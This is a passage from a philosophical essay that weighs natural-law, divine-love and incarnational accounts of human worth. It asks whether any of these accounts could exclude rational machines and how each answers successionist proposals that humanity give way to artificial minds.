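The example fits infants and coma patients, who will one day reason, better than it fits the woman without language, who never will. The philosopher Jeff McMahan considers people like her in *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005). He criticises a common version of the kind-based argument, which gives an individual the status of the normal members of her kind. Defenders apply it even to anencephalic infants, who are born without cerebral hemispheres and are never conscious. They say that having hemispheres is part of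 human nature, and so part of these infants' nature too. McMahan answers that a trait merely typical of a kind is not part of the nature of a member who lacks it.

He suspects that people like this version because it raises the status of the vulnerable, so he tests it on a case where it would lower someone's status. Suppose every human being inherits original sin and deserves hell unless Jesus saves her, but God left it out of one particular woman, who has never heard of Jesus. If God should treat individuals according to the nature of their kind, he should send her to hell with the rest. Most people would think a just God would judge her by what she is actually like.

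McMahan also gives little moral weight to the bare fact of belonging to the same species. He regards it as a matter of genealogy, genes or the ability to interbreed, and so as more like belonging to the same race than like being someone's parent. Lee and George can agree, since their criterion for moral worth is rational nature rather than species.

Lee also gives up the version that McMahan attacks. He accepts that an individual cannot have worth just because typical members of her kind have the relevant property, and that she must have it herself, but he claims that severely disabled people do have it. An anencephalic infant began life with a genetic programme for growing a whole brain, but something impeded it. Lee says that as long as part of the brain is there, nobody can rule out that surgeons will one day learn to correct the defect. He regards total brain death, however, as the death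 of the human being, so a body on a ventilator with no functioning brain is no longer a person.

McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, had already raised a difficulty for this reply. Genes direct the growth of a brain once. As far as anyone knows, they cannot direct its reconstruction after it has grown wrongly, so the capacity seems to disappear early in life. In other cases the genes themselves are defective, and the child was apparently never on course to reason. If doctors gave her working genes, they might be giving her a new capacity rather than freeing one she already had.

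Lee says that a being without any radical capacity for reason would not be human. This protects the claim that every human has a rational nature, partly by building it into the definition of "human", but leaves open whether a particular child counts as human. His remark that recovery is always conceivable is a good reason to give her the benefit of the doubt, but it doesn't show that she has the capacity now.

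A believer in Aquinas's account of the soul has a firmer answer. If the soul is what makes a living human body alive, then a living human child has a rational soul whatever is wrong with her genes. McMahan asks anyone who relies on souls, among other things, when they first appeared in evolution, whether anyone could have noticed the difference, and what happens to the soul when an embryo splits into twins. The kind-based argument passes the test of coverage if this doctrine of the soul is true. Without it, the hardest cases remain doubtful, and natural law seems to depend more on religious belief than its defenders would like.

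### Whether a machine could have a rational nature

Lee and George state that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is enough for full moral worth but is not the criterion for it. On their view, people would owe full respect to any rational extraterrestrials they discovered. This is a good answer to the charge of speciesism because it gives a reason for valuing humans that does not depend on their species. The drawback is that the reason might also apply to machines.

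People would presumably recognise rational extraterrestrials by what they did. Lee and George think that any group of beings that had a power like human intelligence for long would eventually show it in characteristic effects, and they list language with syntax, art and religion among the things conceptual thought makes possible. Machines now produce fluent language and pictures, but Lee and George deny that such products are enough to show such a power. A computer can follow the rule that leads from "if it rains, the grass is wet" and "the grass is not wet" to "it is not raining", but they say it does so because someone programmed it to, without understanding why the inference is valid. Language models now learn most such rules from text instead of having engineers write them in, but the distinction between following a pattern and understanding it would still hold.

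So Lee and George need a reason to treat the same behaviour as evidence of understanding in an extraterrestrial but not in a machine. The most ambitious reason available is a proof that no physical process could be an act of understanding.

### Ross's argument that thought is not physical

James Ross, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, published the proof in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). In outline:

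1. Some thinking, such as adding or drawing a valid inference, is determinate, which means that it has one exact form and not another incompatible with it.
2. No physical process is determinate in this sense.
3. So some thinking is not a wholly physical process.

To defend the second step Ross borrowed an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as high as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then asks how she knows that by "plus" she has always meant addition, and not a function called "quus":

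- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both addition and quus, and if she meant quus, the right answer is 5. Practice on larger numbers would not have helped, because the sceptic can define another function that differs from addition at a still higher number.

Ross applied this to calculating machines. Everything a pocket calculator ever does fits addition, but it also fits countless functions that differ from addition only for inputs the calculator will never reach. If it printed 5 one day, its owner would say it was broken. But that would be a fault only if the machine was supposed to add, and its circuits don't determine what it was supposed to do, so one would have to ask the designer. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function is in use. Ross wrote that "the machine adds the way puppets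 walk", concluding that it performs no such function at all and only imitates one.

He argued that people cannot be in the same position. If a woman's reasoning only approximated a valid form, none of her conclusions would follow from her premises. The claim that people merely simulate addition also defeats itself, because anyone who makes it must have a definite idea of the addition they say people fail to perform. Feser adds that a materialist who thinks nobody ever reasons validly has no valid argument for materialism.

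If this argument works, it excludes machines however much the technology improves, whereas Dorobantu's appeal relies on what AI currently does badly. Ross allowed that machines get the right results, "perhaps even more reliably than we do", without changing his conclusion. The drawback is that nothing a machine did could count in its favour, even if Ross was wrong about it.

### Criticisms of the proof

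Ross's most persistent critic is Peter Dillard, whose *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) led to an exchange with Feser. Dillard objects that Ross shows only that people cannot tell from the physical facts which function is in use, not that there is no answer. He invents a process called "schmitosis", which is identical to mitosis, the ordinary division of cells, up to some enormous number of divisions and then yields a completely different set of chromosomes. Every observed division fits both descriptions, yet nobody infers that cells are not really undergoing mitosis or that mitosis is immaterial.

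Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that the cases are not parallel, because thoughts have meanings and cell divisions do not. This is only partly convincing, because Ross's second premise covers every physical process, including those in calculators, which don't mean anything by their sums either. Ross's original article contains a better reply. He allowed that nature contains definite structures such as benzene rings, but argued that a description of a benzene ring has to mention the atoms that compose it, while addition is a pure form that is not tied to any material. But if physical things can be definite in one way, the argument still needs a reason why a brain could not be definite in the way that thinking requires.

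Two other objections are easier to answer. Robert Pasnau complained that a similar argument in Aquinas confuses a thought with what it is about, as if a thought about a red car had to be red. Feser points out that Ross attributes determinacy to the act of thinking, not just to its object. Brian Leftow suggested that the physical world around a thinker might supply the determinacy that her brain lacks. Feser answers that a brain together with its surroundings is only a larger physical system, and the sceptic can ask the same question about it.

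The hardest problem for Ross comes from Kripke, who meant his puzzle to apply to minds as well as machines. The woman can search her memory for the mental images or silent words that accompanied her sums, but these will fit quus as well as they fit plus. Feser agrees about images, which Aristotelians regard as bodily. But he holds that a concept is a sign with no nature apart from its meaning, so nothing about it is left to interpret. Kripke had considered a basic mental state of this kind and called the proposal "desperate" because it leaves the state a complete mystery. Feser answers that a mystery is better than the incoherent claim that nobody ever means anything.

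He may be right. But if a defender of Ross can introduce a basic state that simply has its meaning, a materialist can ask why a brain or a machine could not be in such a state. Calling the state immaterial does not explain why it means addition rather than some other function. Ross and Feser make a strong case that nobody can reduce meaning to the physical facts Kripke's sceptic considers. Their case that only something immaterial can mean anything is weaker, and they need it to exclude machines.

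Even a sound proof would not settle the matter alone, because it applies to brains as much as to computers. If humans add, it is because they have something more than a working brain, which raises the question of whether a machine might have it too. Feser answers that a computer is an artefact, whose parts have functions only because designers and users assign them, whereas the parts of an animal belong together by nature. On the Aristotelian account, a soul is the form of a living thing, and a computer is not alive. This reasoning would exclude present-day hardware, but perhaps not an organism that engineers had assembled from living cells. A natural law theorist also could not exclude a being just because technicians helped to create it, since that would exclude children conceived in a laboratory.

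### What follows if machines can be persons

Even if Ross's proof fails, existing machines may not be persons. A natural law theorist would lose the guarantee that no machine is a person and would have to look at the evidence. She could also appeal to the other half of Boethius's definition and deny that an AI is an individual substance. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and it is hard to say whether the individual would be the stored file or one of the copies. But if something really understood and chose, uncertainty about how to count it would be a poor reason to mistreat it.

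If a machine did have a rational nature, it would have full moral worth by Lee and George's principles. Nobody could rightly own it, or delete it because a newer version had come out, and presumably it would keep its worth while switched off, as a patient in a coma does. But however well it reasoned, it would have no more worth than the woman without language, because Lee and George hold that worth does not vary with ability. Humans and such machines would be equals, and neither could rightly kill or enslave the other for the sake of a better universe.

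Equality therefore rules out the extermination that Sutton was prepared to accept. But like any ban on killing, it does not rule out a voluntary decline in the human population. To object to that, a natural law theorist has to explain why it is good for human life to continue.

### Whether the argument from human goods stands alone

Lee and George hold that reasons for action must end in goods worth pursuing for their own sake, including life and health, knowledge, aesthetic experience, friendship and inner harmony. Each of these fulfils the person who takes part in it. A machine's knowledge does not make a human being wise, just as one person's health does not cure another. Humans therefore have something to do that no successor could do for them, even one that was conscious, rational and happy.

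The argument is strongest against displacement. *Human Reason, the Inclination to Procreation and Education of Offspring, and Society* (2024) observes that Aquinas's third inclination, towards the good according to reason, brings natural law into politics. If machines fed, amused and governed people, those people would lack the goods of deliberating and choosing together, however content they were. People can have these goods without being better than machines at deliberating and choosing, just as chess players can enjoy chess without beating computers. The objection therefore applies to arrangements in which human judgement no longer decides anything, not to machines being cleverer.

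Aquinas also offers an objection to Shiller's proposal that humanity dwindle. To explain how monks and nuns could live well if nature inclines people to have children, he argued that the duty to have them falls on the human community and not on each member. Ben Azzai gave much the same excuse. A monk may therefore leave parenthood to others, but humanity as a whole would fail in its duty if it agreed to die out.

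A successionist could question whether only humans can carry on these goods. Lee and George hold that the fulfilment worth pursuing is that of anyone "like me", and by this they mean anyone who shares rational agency. They say that people should pursue and respect the basic goods in any being with a rational nature. If machines had such a nature, their knowledge and friendships would count as well, and the argument would no longer favour humans. A natural law theorist can restore the preference by returning to Aquinas's inclinations, which give people particular responsibility for their own lives and children. This gives only humans a reason to favour humans, much as a parent has a reason to save her own child first, and an impartial observer would not have to share it.

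Natural law gives stronger grounds for resisting Shiller's claim that artificial lives would contain far more well-being. Lee and George deny that pleasure is the measure of a good life. They describe a student choosing between law school and medical school, each of which offers something the other lacks, so that neither is better in every respect. If a human future and an artificial one differ in the same way, no amount of machine happiness simply outweighs the human goods that would be lost. But the student may reasonably choose either school, so it is easier to show that humans have no obligation to make way for machines than to show that doing so would be wrong.

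To show that, a natural lawyer would probably turn to intention. Lee and George hold that it is always wrong to intentionally deprive an innocent human being of a basic good. Shiller's plan deprives no existing human being of anything, so the rule would have to be extended to cover it. A species that set out to ensure there would be no more human beings would arguably be acting against the good of human life, unlike a couple who have no children because they are poor or busy. This objection would not apply to an extinction that nobody intended, in which each couple had its own ordinary reasons for staying childless. Aquinas's communal duty would still apply, but only if the inclination to raise children reveals a real good. Evolution would have given people that inclination whether or not humanity's survival was worth anything. Aquinas could trust the inclination because he believed that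 God had made human nature well.

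## God's love as the source of human worth

Under natural law, it is hard to show that the woman without language has the same worth by nature as everyone else, unless she has the kind of soul that Aquinas described. The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Protestant who taught at Yale, builds his theory around people like her. He thinks that they have worth because God loves them, and that no fact about their abilities could explain it. This is bestowed worth, which a being has because someone loves, chooses or honours it.

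Such a theory could give a short answer to successionists, who compare humans with machines that are cleverer or happier. If human worth doesn't depend on comparison, humans would keep all of it even if machines surpassed them in every way.

### What a ground of human rights has to do

For Wolterstorff, a right is a legitimate claim to a certain kind of treatment, and not every good thing is a right. In *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?*, Wolterstorff (2009) remarks that it would be a great good in his life if the Rijksmuseum gave him a Rembrandt for his living room, but the museum does not wrong him by keeping it. People have a right to something only when withholding it would not fit their worth. So God does not have to issue rights by decree. In *Look elsewhere for agonistic social ontology*, a reply to a critic, Wolterstorff writes that worth is enough to give people rights and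 that "no conferral is needed in addition".

A human right is one for which being human is the only qualification. The United Nations' declarations base such rights on human dignity but do not explain where that dignity comes from, because the drafters could not agree. Wolterstorff thinks it must have a source, which every human being must have, only human beings may have, and which must account for a worth greater than any animal's. Redmond (2017), in *Against Wolterstorff’s Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights*, states the last condition more broadly, saying that the source must explain why certain ways of treating any human being, however impaired, are unacceptable.

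These conditions are close to the tests of coverage, exclusion and reason. But Wolterstorff was comparing humans with animals, so a theory could meet his conditions and still fail to exclude a machine.

### The seesaw and the broken car

Wolterstorff starts with the usual secular candidate, the capacity for rational agency, and keeps adjusting it to fit the first two conditions:

1. The capacity to act for reasons. Some of the higher animals seem to have this too.
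2. The capacity to form, follow and revise a plan of life. No animal has it, but neither do people with Alzheimer's disease or in a permanent coma.
3. Having that capacity now or having had it in the past. This brings in people with dementia but not infants.
4. Having it, having had it, or being on course to have it. Healthy infants now qualify, but people with severe mental impairments from birth do not.
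5. Belonging to a species whose properly formed members have the capacity once they mature. Every human being qualifies and no animal does.

The fifth property, membership of a species whose other members can plan their lives, is not very impressive. A chimpanzee that actually acts for reasons has something better, and an artificial agent that made and revised long plans would have something better still. Wolterstorff calls the trade-off a seesaw, because every change that includes more humans lowers the value of what they share. His reasoning follows the argument from marginal cases, but unlike Singer, he keeps equal human worth and stops trying to base it on capacities.

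Lee and George would say that Wolterstorff should have looked at human nature itself. Wolterstorff considers this and compares human nature to the design of a car. He admires one neighbour's car. His other neighbour has the same model, but it works so badly that the mechanics advise scrapping it. Wolterstorff would not tell the second neighbour to treasure the car for its design. Anyone who would tell him that must still decide whether a BMW that doesn't run is worth more than a Ford that does, and Wolterstorff would take the Ford.

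The analogy with a car that will never start is weaker than it looks, because people value cars for driving. Lee and George deny that people matter for what they can do, so anyone who agrees with them can reject the comparison. But they still need to explain why a nature gives so much worth to someone who will never be able to use it.

Wolterstorff makes the same complaint about the image of God. If the image is a capacity, or a role that requires capacities, some people do not bear it. If it is just human nature, the question about the car comes back. (In the lecture he does not consider the possibility, suggested by von Rad's comparison with a king's statue, that God might appoint someone to a role she cannot perform.) He therefore looks for a relation to God that presupposes no capacities, and proposes that God loves every human being redemptively, permanently and equally. The woman without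 language stands in that relation as fully as anyone. Wolterstorff claims that belief in God can account for the rights of all human beings and that no secular theory so far has done so. He does not claim to have proved that God exists.

### Nathan's toy

In *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008), Wolterstorff chose attachment as the kind of love that could bestow worth. He describes a boy named Nathan who loves a stuffed animal. Nathan knows that it is ugly and that others are nicer, but this is the one he has bonded with. Love as attraction, in Wolterstorff's terms, could not bestow worth because it responds to worth that is already there. Love as benevolence improves the beloved's life, but the improvement does not depend on the love, since a hungry man is just as well fed if the giver had some other motive.

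Nathan would presumably refuse to swap his toy for a better one. The toy is irreplaceable because he is attached to it, not because it has a quality that a manufacturer could build into another toy. Attachment is therefore a promising reply to Shiller, who could not easily see what irreplaceable value humans might have.

The theologian Miroslav Volf, reviewing the book for Christianity Today, doubted that God's attachment to people could be much like Nathan's. Children choose toys that already appeal to them, get some benefit from them, bond with them over time, and love only some of them. God put in people whatever worth he finds there, gains nothing from them, and does not grow fonder of them over time. He must also be attached to every person if his attachment is to ground human rights. Volf thinks such an attachment is hard to tell apart from benevolence. He would rather trace human worth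 to God's delight in, and care for, creatures "who can themselves give and receive love". This view is attractive, but the word "can" makes worth depend on a capacity again. It is then doubtful whether people in a permanent coma have this worth, and a machine that could love would qualify for it.

Redmond reports that Wolterstorff gave up on attachment for a different reason. If someone burns Nathan's toy, she wrongs Nathan, not the toy. In the same way, God's attachment to a woman would explain why a man who hurts her wrongs God, but not why he wrongs her. This is a serious problem for a theory of human rights, because human rights are claims that people themselves hold.

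### The monarch's friends

Wolterstorff now appeals to love as the desire for friendship. In his analogy, a good and beloved monarch is lonely and decides to befriend a few of his subjects, who will list his friendship among the honours on their CVs. Wolterstorff argues that this honour gives them new worth, and his evidence is that other people can now wrong them in a new way. For example, a neighbour whom the monarch passed over would snub them by saying "Big deal!" On Wolterstorff's account, God wants to be friends with every human being, so every human being has this kind of honour.

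This version gives God a reason to choose humans over crocodiles. The blogger Wollen explains in *Does God Ground Human Rights?* that, on Wolterstorff's view, a rational God would want friendship only with beings who could return it, which crocodiles by their nature cannot do. Many humans cannot return it either, but God can give them back that ability after death.

The talk of restoring an ability brings human nature back into the theory. The woman without language never had the ability, so God would be completing her as the kind of being she is, rather than giving back something she had lost. Wolterstorff can say that her nature only makes her eligible for God's offer, and that the offer gives her worth. But he now relies on that nature to distinguish her from a crocodile, having earlier compared it to the design of a broken car.

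Wollen asks why God could not do as much for an ape. Suppose God gradually improved the brain of an ape named Chunky until she could know and love him. She might no longer count as an ape, but she would still be Chunky, so God seems to have a reason to offer her his friendship now. The same reasoning might apply to an artificial agent, since an omnipotent God could presumably give it whatever inner life it lacks. One could answer that a machine with no inner life, unlike an ape, is not yet anyone, so God would be creating someone new rather than improving someone who already existed. That seems right, but the answer would not exclude a machine that was already conscious.

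### Whether an honour raises a person's worth

Redmond attacks the step from honour to worth. He calls one of the monarch's friends James, and supposes that the monarch in fact has no interest in him, though James and his neighbour both believe he does. The neighbour's "Big deal!" would wrong James in just the same way, so the wrong cannot depend on the monarch's actual friendship. Or suppose James has won a new car. Sneering at that would be wrong too, yet nobody thinks the car has raised his worth as a person. Redmond explains the wrong as disrespect for someone who already has worth, shown through contempt for something good in his life. Wolterstorff had himself distinguished what is good in a person's life from what adds to her worth, but Redmond suspects that he neglects the distinction here.

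Redmond's examples remove Wolterstorff's reason for thinking that God's friendship bestows worth, though they do not prove that it bestows none. They also show that the story of the monarch depends on James having mattered before the monarch noticed him. If the monarch pinned a medal on a rock, a passer-by who laughed would not wrong the rock. Wolterstorff needs a case in which an honour makes it possible to wrong something that nobody could wrong before.

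Even if God's love bestows worth, one might ask why that should matter to anyone else. Nathan's sister has a reason to be careful with his toy, but mainly because she cares about Nathan. Vallier (2023), in *Human rights and divine holiness*, suggests a similar answer. If someone you love values art, that may give you a reason to value it too, so a person who loves God has a reason to value everyone God loves. This is a reason rather than a mere preference for one's own kind, but it depends on loving God.

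### Wessling's dilemma

In 2014 the philosopher Jordan Wessling put a dilemma to Wolterstorff similar to Plato's question in *Euthyphro* about whether God favours things because they are good. Either God has to love every human being in the way that bestows worth, or he could have chosen not to.

If God has to love human beings, something about them must make his love certain, since he does not have to love slugs in the same way. That feature may well be enough to give humans their worth without God's love. If it is their potential for friendship with God, for example, one could say that people matter because they have that potential.

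If God could have withheld his love, he might have made a world in which he loved everyone except newborn babies, or everyone except people with Alzheimer's disease. On Wolterstorff's theory, the people he left out would lack human dignity. But those who believe in human dignity usually think that babies would have it in any world where they existed. Vallier similarly objects that God's love, as Wolterstorff describes it, "floats free from human nature" and so cannot explain why all humans have rights.

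A believer might reply that God has to love people because of his own nature, not theirs. A perfectly good creator could not fail to love a child he had made, just as a good mother could not fail to love hers. This would explain why babies have worth, but God also made slugs, so it doesn't explain why babies have special worth. If he must love babies in a special way because they are persons, or will be, then their worth seems to come from being persons. Wollen, who thinks Wessling has found the theory's main flaw, says other replies of this sort fail for the same reason.

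Still, a feature can make love for someone appropriate without being the source of her full worth. A girl's need for a home may be a good reason for a couple to adopt her, but the adoption is what makes her their daughter. Ballard (2024), in *Incarnational Human Dignity*, gives a related answer on behalf of a different theory, saying that God can respond to what people could become rather than to a worth they already have. The first half of the dilemma therefore shows only that God's love might be superfluous.

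Vallier himself explains human worth partly through God and partly through human nature. In his view, God is love, so beings with the capacity to love resemble him, and he makes their nature holy by giving it that capacity. To include people with severe disabilities, Vallier assumes that the soul keeps the capacity even when the body cannot express it. His account therefore depends on a doctrine of the soul, as natural law does in the hardest cases.

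### An artificial mind that God could love

Shiller supposes that an artificial agent that reasons better than any human is conscious and capable of religious insight. We can also suppose that God could love it.

If God must love anyone capable of friendship with him, he must love the agent. The agent would then have the same bestowed worth as a human being, but no more, because its intelligence would not earn it more of his love. Lee and George's principles led to the same equality, but based it on rational nature instead of God's love.

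A believer could widen or narrow the group that God must love. If God must love everything he has made, the group includes slugs, and his love no longer gives humans special worth. If he must love human beings because they are human, the agent is excluded, but the believer then has to explain why being human should guarantee God's love when being a conscious mind that prays does not. Without an explanation, Page's complaint of speciesism could also apply to God.

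If God is free to love whom he likes, he might love humans and not the artificial agent. But nobody could discover this by examining the agent. People would have to rely on revelation, and the Bible does not discuss artificial minds. A religious successionist might even claim that God now favours the machines, and quote John the Baptist's warning that God could raise up children for Abraham out of stones (Matthew 3:9). Wolterstorff would answer that God loves human beings permanently. If God has committed himself to them, he will not abandon them for a better creature, and their worth is secure even though he was free not to commit himself. But God could keep that commitment and love machines too.

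Wolterstorff's theory can hold either that God loves humans for a reason, which might also apply to a machine, or that God is free to exclude every machine without a reason. It is hard to see how the theory could explain excluding machines unless something about human nature already settles the matter.

### Love without comparison

Perhaps God can love someone without having a reason to prefer her to everyone else. The charge that a free choice is arbitrary tends to assume that a reason for loving someone must also be a reason for preferring her. The philosopher Robert Adams challenges this assumption in *Must God Create the Best?* (1972), where he argues against Leibniz's view that a perfectly good God would create the best world he could. Adams replies that God might create and love less excellent creatures out of grace, a disposition to love that does not depend on the merit of the person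 loved. A gracious person sees what is valuable in someone without worrying about whether he could have found more of it elsewhere.

On this view, love can have reasons without going only to the best candidate. A woman can say why she loves her husband without having checked that nobody better was available, and she is not irrational if she stays with him when somebody better turns up. God could love humans in the same way, knowing that cleverer creatures were possible. In *Christian Liberty* (1988), Adams describes God's love as "in its very nature grace" and not something people can earn. If so, humans will not lose God's love when they are no longer the most capable creatures.

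Adams also tests a principle close to Shiller's, that it is wrong to knowingly bring into existence a less excellent being than one could have. He notes that people do not blame a man for breeding goldfish when he could have bred dogs. He then imagines a drug that would give a couple a child with vastly superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness. Adams does not think they would do anything wrong by having an ordinary child instead, though he expects some disagreement. If every couple had this choice and the drug cost little, Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle would imply that they should take it. Adams says he is assuming, without proving, that utilitarian standards of goodness are mistaken, so his examples will not persuade a convinced utilitarian. But many people who are unsure about artificial minds will have a firm view about the couple, and for them the case is evidence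 against Shiller's premise.

Grace is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. It helps the rest of Wolterstorff's theory less, because it does not answer Redmond's question of how love raises a person's worth. If a gracious God sees something valuable in people, they have some value before he loves them. Adams can accept this because he was not trying to derive human worth from God's love. Wolterstorff was, and if he grants people much prior value, God's love becomes superfluous to his theory. Grace also gives God no reason to exclude the agent, because a God who loves without comparing would not withhold love from a machine because humans came first.

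### What God's love would forbid

God's love for every human being rules out extermination, as a ban on killing does. But it does not obviously rule out Shiller's voluntary decline, because everyone alive during the decline could still enjoy that love in full. Adams argues that nobody can wrong a being by failing to create it. On that view, the artificial minds people could build have no claim to be created, but neither do the children people could have.

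Adams imagines a couple who take a drug to conceive a child with a severe intellectual disability, because they want such a child to love and care for. The child is happy and would not otherwise have existed, so Adams concludes that they have not wronged the child. But he thinks they have sinned against God by failing to respect his purposes for human life. He says people have no right to try to have as offspring "just any kind of being" whose life would be pleasant and of some value.

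This would be a reason against creating successors designed only to be happy, if they counted as humanity's offspring. But Adams allows genetic changes that would make children better able to enter into God's purposes, and a successionist could say that a wise and devout machine would enter into them better than any human. Adams also writes that God's intentions extend to the offspring "(if any)" of human beings, so this rule does not require people to have offspring.

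Attachment, the version that Wolterstorff abandoned because it explained only a wrong to God, may do better here. A voluntary extinction may have no human victim, so a wrong to God may be the only wrong. In *Human value revisited*, Rauser (2015) thinks that a "personal history of bonded attachment" between God and the human species is part of what gives the species its value. He compares this history to the story of the Velveteen Rabbit, a toy that becomes real through a child's love. If God is attached to humankind as Nathan is to his stuffed animal, people who arrange humankind's end destroy something that God treasures and would not exchange for a better replacement.

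Even this would not clearly rule out Shiller's small communities, in which the species survives. It would also allow a future in which machines run everything and treat people kindly, since Nathan can love his toy without giving it a say in anything. The argument further requires God to be attached to the species itself and not only to its members, because he could go on loving them after they died. As evidence of this attachment, Rauser says that God chose to redeem all of creation by identifying himself with one species, *Homo sapiens*, in the incarnation.

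## The incarnation as a reason to value human nature

Christians believe that God the Son took on a human nature in Jesus Christ. Rauser treats this as evidence of God's attachment to the human species, but some writers go further and claim that God raised the worth of every human being by becoming one. Machines are hard to exclude under Wolterstorff's theory because God could love a machine as well as a person, and nobody could tell. The incarnation is harder to extend to machines because Christians regard it as an event in Roman Judea about two thousand years ago, in which God took on human nature and no other.

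### One person, two natures

In 451 a council of bishops at Chalcedon, in what is now Istanbul, agreed on wording that most churches still accept. *The Chalcedonian Definition* describes Jesus as one person in two natures, "perfect in Godhead and perfect in manhood". He shares the Father's nature as God and everyone else's nature as a human being, except that he did not sin. The bishops added that the two natures do not blend. Jesus therefore has whatever makes anyone human, including a "reasonable soul", and is neither half god and half man nor God merely appearing to be human.

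The bishops mentioned the soul because of an earlier dispute. The fourth-century bishop Apollinarius taught that Christ had a human body but no human mind, because God the Son did the mind's work. The best-known reply is in *Letters (Division I)* by Gregory of Nazianzus, also called Gregory Nazianzen. He told a priest named Cledonius, "that which He has not assumed He has not healed", where "assumed" means "taken on". Gregory reasoned that all of human nature had fallen into sin, so Christ had to take on all of it to restore it. The mind needed this most, because it had received God's command and disobeyed. Gregory argued that a Christ with a human shape but no human mind might as well have the soul of an ox, and that he himself would then have been boasting "of an honour which had been bestowed upon another".

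Gregory's rule includes the woman without language, even though he also called intellect the most essential part of a human being. The rule is about what Christ took on, which was a complete human nature, and she has a human nature whether or not she can use its powers. The incarnation therefore includes her more easily than natural law does, because nobody has to prove that she has a hidden capacity for reason. It may be enough that she belongs to the same family as Christ. According to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary of Aquinas, who was following Augustine, God could have made a new human nature for Christ but took one from Adam's descendants, so that he would defeat the enemy in the nature the enemy had defeated.

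The Second Vatican Council connected the incarnation to human dignity in *Gaudium et Spes*, its *Pastoral Constitution on the Church in the Modern World* (1965). Section 22, in the translation in *Texts from Gaudium et Spes*, says that Christ "fully reveals man to man himself". In other words, people cannot fully understand what a human being is without looking at Christ. The section adds that human nature gained a divine dignity in everyone when Christ took it on, because he united himself in some way with every human being. Papal texts of 2026 still draw on this teaching.

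The phrase "in some way" needs explaining. Aquinas denied that the Son became incarnate in every individual, since the whole human race would then be one divine person. Christians therefore have to explain how God becoming one man affects the worth of everyone else.

It is also unclear whether the incarnation gives people worth or only shows that they have it. Section 19 of *Gaudium et Spes* locates the root of human dignity in God's call to communion with him, which is distinct from the incarnation. Aquinas held a similar view in his *Summa Contra Gentiles* (translated as *Of God and His Creatures*). He admitted that humans are inferior to some other creatures, but thought God made them to be happy by seeing him, and that even the angels have no higher end. He wrote that the incarnation "most aptly" shows this dignity. On this view, the incarnation is evidence of human worth, but the worth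 comes from the call to know God, which God might also extend to a machine. The incarnation can therefore set humans apart from machines only if it adds something beyond that call.

### Ballard's argument from honour

In his Incarnation Thesis, Ballard argues that if Jesus was God incarnate, as Christians have understood him to be, then every human being gains enough worth from this to ground basic rights. Wolterstorff had suggested the idea in passing, alongside his main theory about God's love.

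Ballard distinguishes between possessing a nature and assuming one. The actor Nicolas Cage possesses a human nature, but he never chose it. God the Son could have done without a human nature and chose to have one. Ballard thinks that mere possession would also dignify people, because they would resemble God in a new way and belong to a group with him, which would be like being on a team with Superman. But he bases his argument on the choice:

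1. The Son took on human nature when he could have taken another, such as that of a dolphin, an angel or an intelligent alien.
2. He did so partly out of love for human beings. If he had done it in spite of despising them, it might have been a humiliation.
3. His purpose was wholly good and very important, since he meant to redeem the entire cosmos.
4. A choice like this honours those whose nature he used.
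5. Every human being has that nature.
6. So the incarnation honours every human being, and the honour is a source of worth.

Ballard supports the fourth step with two stories. In one, Abraham Lincoln's pen breaks as he is about to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, and he borrows yours. You would tell your grandchildren about it. In the other, a heroic Allied captain asks an old Dutch farmer if his exhausted company can rest on the farmer's land. The captain has other places to choose from, and is glad to give the farmer a part in defeating the Nazis. The farmer would be proud for the rest of his life.

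Ballard changes the story so that the land belongs to the whole village, because nobody owns human nature the way the farmer owns his fields. The mayor and the milkmaid can then both be proud. This plausibly explains how one man's humanity could matter to everyone without God being incarnate in each person. Ballard also says that to assume one person's human nature is to assume everyone's. Aquinas could agree if Ballard means only that all people share one kind of nature.

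The stories are less successful at showing that an honour raises anyone's worth. Redmond's objection to Wolterstorff's monarch applies here too. If Lincoln had used your pen, murdering you would have been no more wrong afterwards than the day before. The same problem arises for everyone who died before Jesus was born. Ballard thinks the incarnation adds value to every human being who has ever lived, and a believer could explain this by saying that God had always intended it. But then ancient Egyptians get their worth from the intention, and it is not clear what the event adds.

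### The rebel who refuses the honour

The farmer agreed to help, but God did not ask humanity's permission. Ballard imagines a Nietzschean rebel who wants to be free of God and sees the incarnation as something like an enemy occupation. It would be disrespectful to give a Grammy to a composer who thinks the awards are nonsense and has asked the committee to leave him alone, and perhaps God's honour insults the rebel in the same way.

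Ballard replies with the example of a band that wins a Grammy over the protests of its fiddler. The committee cannot honour the band without honouring him, and he has no good reason to take offence. Likewise, God cannot take on human nature without taking on the nature the rebel shares. Ballard also needs to show that the rebel is better off for it, so he describes a duke who hates his king. A toast from a tyrant would be worth little, but a toast from a good and just king honours the duke even if the duke can't stand him.

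This seems right, and it matters for the debate about succession. A man who sees nothing sacred in humanity and would gladly make way for something better is in the fiddler's position. He can decline to care about the honour, but he cannot give it up for himself, let alone for the rest of the band.

### Ballard's answer to the Euthyphro dilemma

A version of Wessling's dilemma also applies to the incarnation. If God became human because humans were already valuable, the incarnation doesn't seem necessary to give them worth. If they are valuable only because he became human, he would seem to have had no more reason to become human than to become a rabbit or a tumbleweed.

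Ballard answers that people can have good reason to save things that are not yet valuable. He might pick up a battered desk from the roadside because he could make it beautiful by sanding and refinishing it. God likewise saw what human beings could become. God also had a reason to become a human rather than a rabbit. On some theories of how Christ reconciled people to God, he had to live a sinless human life on their behalf, and rabbits don't need this because they have not sinned. Ballard finds this explanation persuasive but thinks his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if God had chosen human nature at random, it would still be special because God took it on, just as a pen Lincoln picked at random would still be the one he used to free the slaves.

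This is a good answer to the charge that God chose humans arbitrarily. On this view, he chose them because they were in trouble, not because they were better than anything else.

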